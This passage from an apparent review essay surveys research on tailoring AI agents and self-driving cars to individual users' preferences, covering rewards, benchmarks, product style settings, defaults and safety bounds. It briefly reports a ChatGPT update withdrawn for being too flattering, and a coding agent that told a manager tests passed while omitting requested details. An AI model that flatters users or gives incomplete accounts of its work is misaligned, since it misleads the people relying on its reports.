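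The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants found the number about right in 79% of them. But they felt its questions took more effort, and some complained it asked too many or too general ones. They said it respected the preferences in 67.7% of sessions. Some participants mentioned required formats, such as multiple-choice questions, in their comments, so at least some were probably acting out a preference from the list rather than expressing their own.

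### Users who score on different scales

Agents that learn from users' scores can have problems when one user scores harshly and another generously, even if both rank every answer the same way. A 0.6 may be the highest score the harsh user has ever given, while the generous user may give it to a disappointing answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, keep two rewards apart for this reason. One measures general quality, such as whether the agent completed the task and worked logically, and the other measures how well its behaviour fits the particular user. The algorithm makes several attempts at each request and judges the quality of each attempt against the average of the group. For the personal reward it uses

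personal advantage = (personal reward − baseline) / the user's usual spread

The baseline is the group's average or a floor based on the user's past scores, whichever is higher. Suppose a user's scores have a spread of 0.1 and the floor is 0.7. If today's attempts average 0.5, the baseline is 0.7. An attempt that scores 0.6 is above the group's average, but its advantage is −1, so its personal score counts against it. The algorithm then multiplies each of the two advantages by a fixed weight and adds them.

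On a benchmark for personal assistants, an agent with 8 billion parameters scored 0.833 overall, compared with 0.779 for the strongest rival method. In tests with a smaller model, removing each user's baseline lowered the score from 0.771 to 0.725, and removing the memory of users and useful skills lowered it to 0.701. Remembering how to do things for a user may therefore matter more than the details of the reward.

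Language models gave these scores. As a check, 15 experts rated four systems' answers to 20 tasks without knowing which system had written each one. They also placed this method first, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. However, the experts weren't the users, so they could judge whether an answer fitted a user's written details but not whether that person would have been happy with it.

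### When users have requirements

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current coding agents serve different users. A simulated user first asks for a change to a program, then adds demands that follow from who they are. For example, a student wants an explanation, and a shop owner can't install software. The 100 tasks contain 186 such demands, and an agent passes a task only if it solves the programming problem and meets every demand in that task.

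The best pass rate was 48%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, passed 19%. When the researchers removed the personal demands and everything connected with them, Luna's pass rate rose to 45%. Its success rate on the programming itself also rose, from 24% to 45%, so handling the personal demands had made it worse at programming. Revealing all the demands in the first message raised its pass rate only to 20%.

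The gap for Luna is probably too large, because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that Luna could solve but failed once the personal demands were added. Tasks chosen that way will show a large gap for Luna even if the demands are only moderately difficult in general. The 48% is less affected because it belongs to another model.

Many of the users' demands are further task requirements, so the benchmark measures more than style. For example, one agent tested its work and told a manager that the tests passed, but left out the list of user actions and visible results that the manager had asked for. Another gave a shop owner a way to undo the change, but after trying it out, left the program without the change.

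GPT-6 Luna also played the user and served as a judge. In one session the agent had finished the work, but the simulated user saw an empty list of changes and kept asking for new evidence, so the agent inspected its files and ran its tests again. Simulated users also state their wishes clearly and don't lose patience. The researchers therefore say that human satisfaction needs separate validation.

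### Real drivers and simulated passengers

Driving is a better test because researchers can record how real people differ. For *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people filled in a questionnaire about themselves and drove through 20 situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turned each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another did the same for stretches of driving. Training made the two lists more similar when they came from the same person and less similar when they didn't. The driving policy then received the list from the questionnaire as its description of the user.

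To test whether the policy drove like a given person, the researchers grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and checked whether the policy's drives fell into the right group. They did so 92% of the time for two drivers from the training data and 83% of the time for two new drivers. For a policy conditioned only on weights for speed and comfort, the rate was between 25% and 58%. The percentages seem to be based on 12 routes per driver, so 92% would be 11 of 12. Still, the gap is large for all four drivers, which suggests that two weights are too few to describe how somebody drives.

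Ten evaluators also compared the policy's driving with each driver's recordings, and their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. But nobody asked the drivers whether they would like to be driven that way.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they believed to be their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. Copying their driving would therefore produce a car that was more aggressive than they wanted. Asking whether they wanted the car to drive like them could lead to the same mistake, because they might sincerely say yes. Letting people try a few styles and choose among them avoids both problems. Preferences also depended on the traffic situation, so one choice may not be enough.

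Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, try to learn from passengers' reactions instead. Their car plans ten seconds ahead and weighs speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness. They assume that a passenger prefers the trip on which he or she showed more positive emotions, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to update the three weights. Because the car computes each plan afresh, it can use new weights immediately, without training on them first.

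The passengers were all simulated. One cared only about speed, one about a mixture of things, and one about speed until motion sickness passed a threshold, after which her emotion score fell sharply. Each was tested at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, and the average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases. The third passenger exposed a limitation, because a weighted sum represents thresholds like hers badly.

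### Settings in products

Companies already sell agents whose style users can adjust. In April 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that a single default couldn't capture every preference of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Later that year it offered a menu of styles, including Professional, Friendly and Efficient. In February 2026 it let users of Codex, its coding agent, choose between a terse, pragmatic style and a more conversational one, and said the choice didn't affect the agent's capabilities.

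These settings are a sensible way to handle different preferences about tone. They may do less for the two parents, who disagree about whether the agent should ask a question at all, because a terse or friendly agent can still either ask questions or guess.

### The effort of choosing, and the people who never do

Each setting adds work for the user, who has to find it, understand it and try it out. Tuning AMOR's seven weights for one movement took a day, even for the researchers who had built the system. For most users, a developer would have to reduce the choice to a few named options or examples.

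Whether even that setting is worth the trouble depends on the default. In the earlier example, 60% of people slightly prefer Quick to Careful (10 points against 9) and 40% strongly prefer Careful (10 against 0). If Careful is the default, the setting can add at most one point for anyone, so a person who finds menus annoying may reasonably ignore it.

Now suppose that only one person in ten in each group changes the setting. The average is 6.4 if the default is Quick and 9.46 if it is Careful. The choice of default matters far more than whether the setting exists. The developer has to make that choice for everybody, using one of the rules for combining preferences. People who suffer badly under a default have more reason to change it, but they can act on that reason only if they know the setting can be changed.

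Some evidence suggests that many people don't look at the settings. In August 2025, shortly after ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a slower reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the share of paying Plus users who used such models on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%. Before the change, these users could already pick a reasoning model from a menu. Some of those who didn't may have known about the option and preferred fast answers, so the figures don't show that all of them had the wrong setting.

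### Guessing wrong

An agent can infer what people want instead of having them choose from a menu, but it can guess wrong. For example, the weights that the search robot learned from 50 comparisons were worse than equal weights. A wrong guess can also be harder to notice than a bad default, because the user may not know that the agent has guessed.

How sure the agent should be depends on how many points a mistake would lose. With the same two groups, Quick scores one point more than Careful for a user in the majority and ten points less for a user in the minority. The agent should therefore use Quick only if it is more than 91% sure that the user belongs to the majority. At 80%, an agent that acts on its best guess would choose Quick, but Careful has the higher expected value, 9.2 against 8.

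A correct guess can also go out of date. Hwang et al. and Mo et al. both assume that a person's preferences stay the same, but a parent who likes being asked questions on Sunday may not like it on a school night. *Drive My Way* addresses this by combining the long-term description with instructions such as "I'm late for work". That seems right, since a direct request is much better evidence of what someone wants now than a profile is. It also helps if the agent shows the user what it has assumed and lets them correct it.

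### Several people, one setting

Mo and colleagues assume a single passenger. A conditioned policy can serve two people at different times, but when they ride together, the car can drive at only one speed. If one is late and the other gets carsick, the passengers need a rule for combining their preferences, and the car can only carry out the result.

Averaging people's settings doesn't necessarily produce a compromise between the behaviours they want. The two designers had k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, so the average is k = 1. With that weight the policy takes the Direct route, which the second designer wanted and the first liked least. People sharing an agent would do better to compare what it does under several settings.

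### Keeping safety out of the setting

A style setting for a car can also loosen its safety margins. In *Drive My Way*, an instruction to drive aggressively raises the weight on speed and lowers the minimum time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if neither changed course. Language models propose these values within fixed bounds, and experts review them. The car drove 25% faster on average under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones, but its success rate was 67.4%, compared with 71.6%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which instructions changed the thresholds but not the weights. That version succeeded about 71% of the time under both instructions, but its average speed was also almost the same. Changing the weights therefore made the styles distinct but the car less reliable, and some of that risk falls on people outside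 the car.

Mo and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the weight on collision risk fixed while the passenger's three weights change. That alone doesn't stop a passenger who strongly prefers speed from getting a riskier plan. The passenger's weights always add up to one, so if the weight on speed rises from a third to 0.9, speed counts 2.7 times as much against collision risk as before.

The more important protection is a separate program that the passenger's preferences can't influence. It checks each plan for the next 1.5 seconds and replaces the command if it predicts a collision or detects the car leaving the road. It intervened in 1.6% of the moments recorded during training, and the full system had no collisions in the simulations. But it relies on predictions of what other cars will do, and Mo and colleagues say it doesn't formally guarantee safety.
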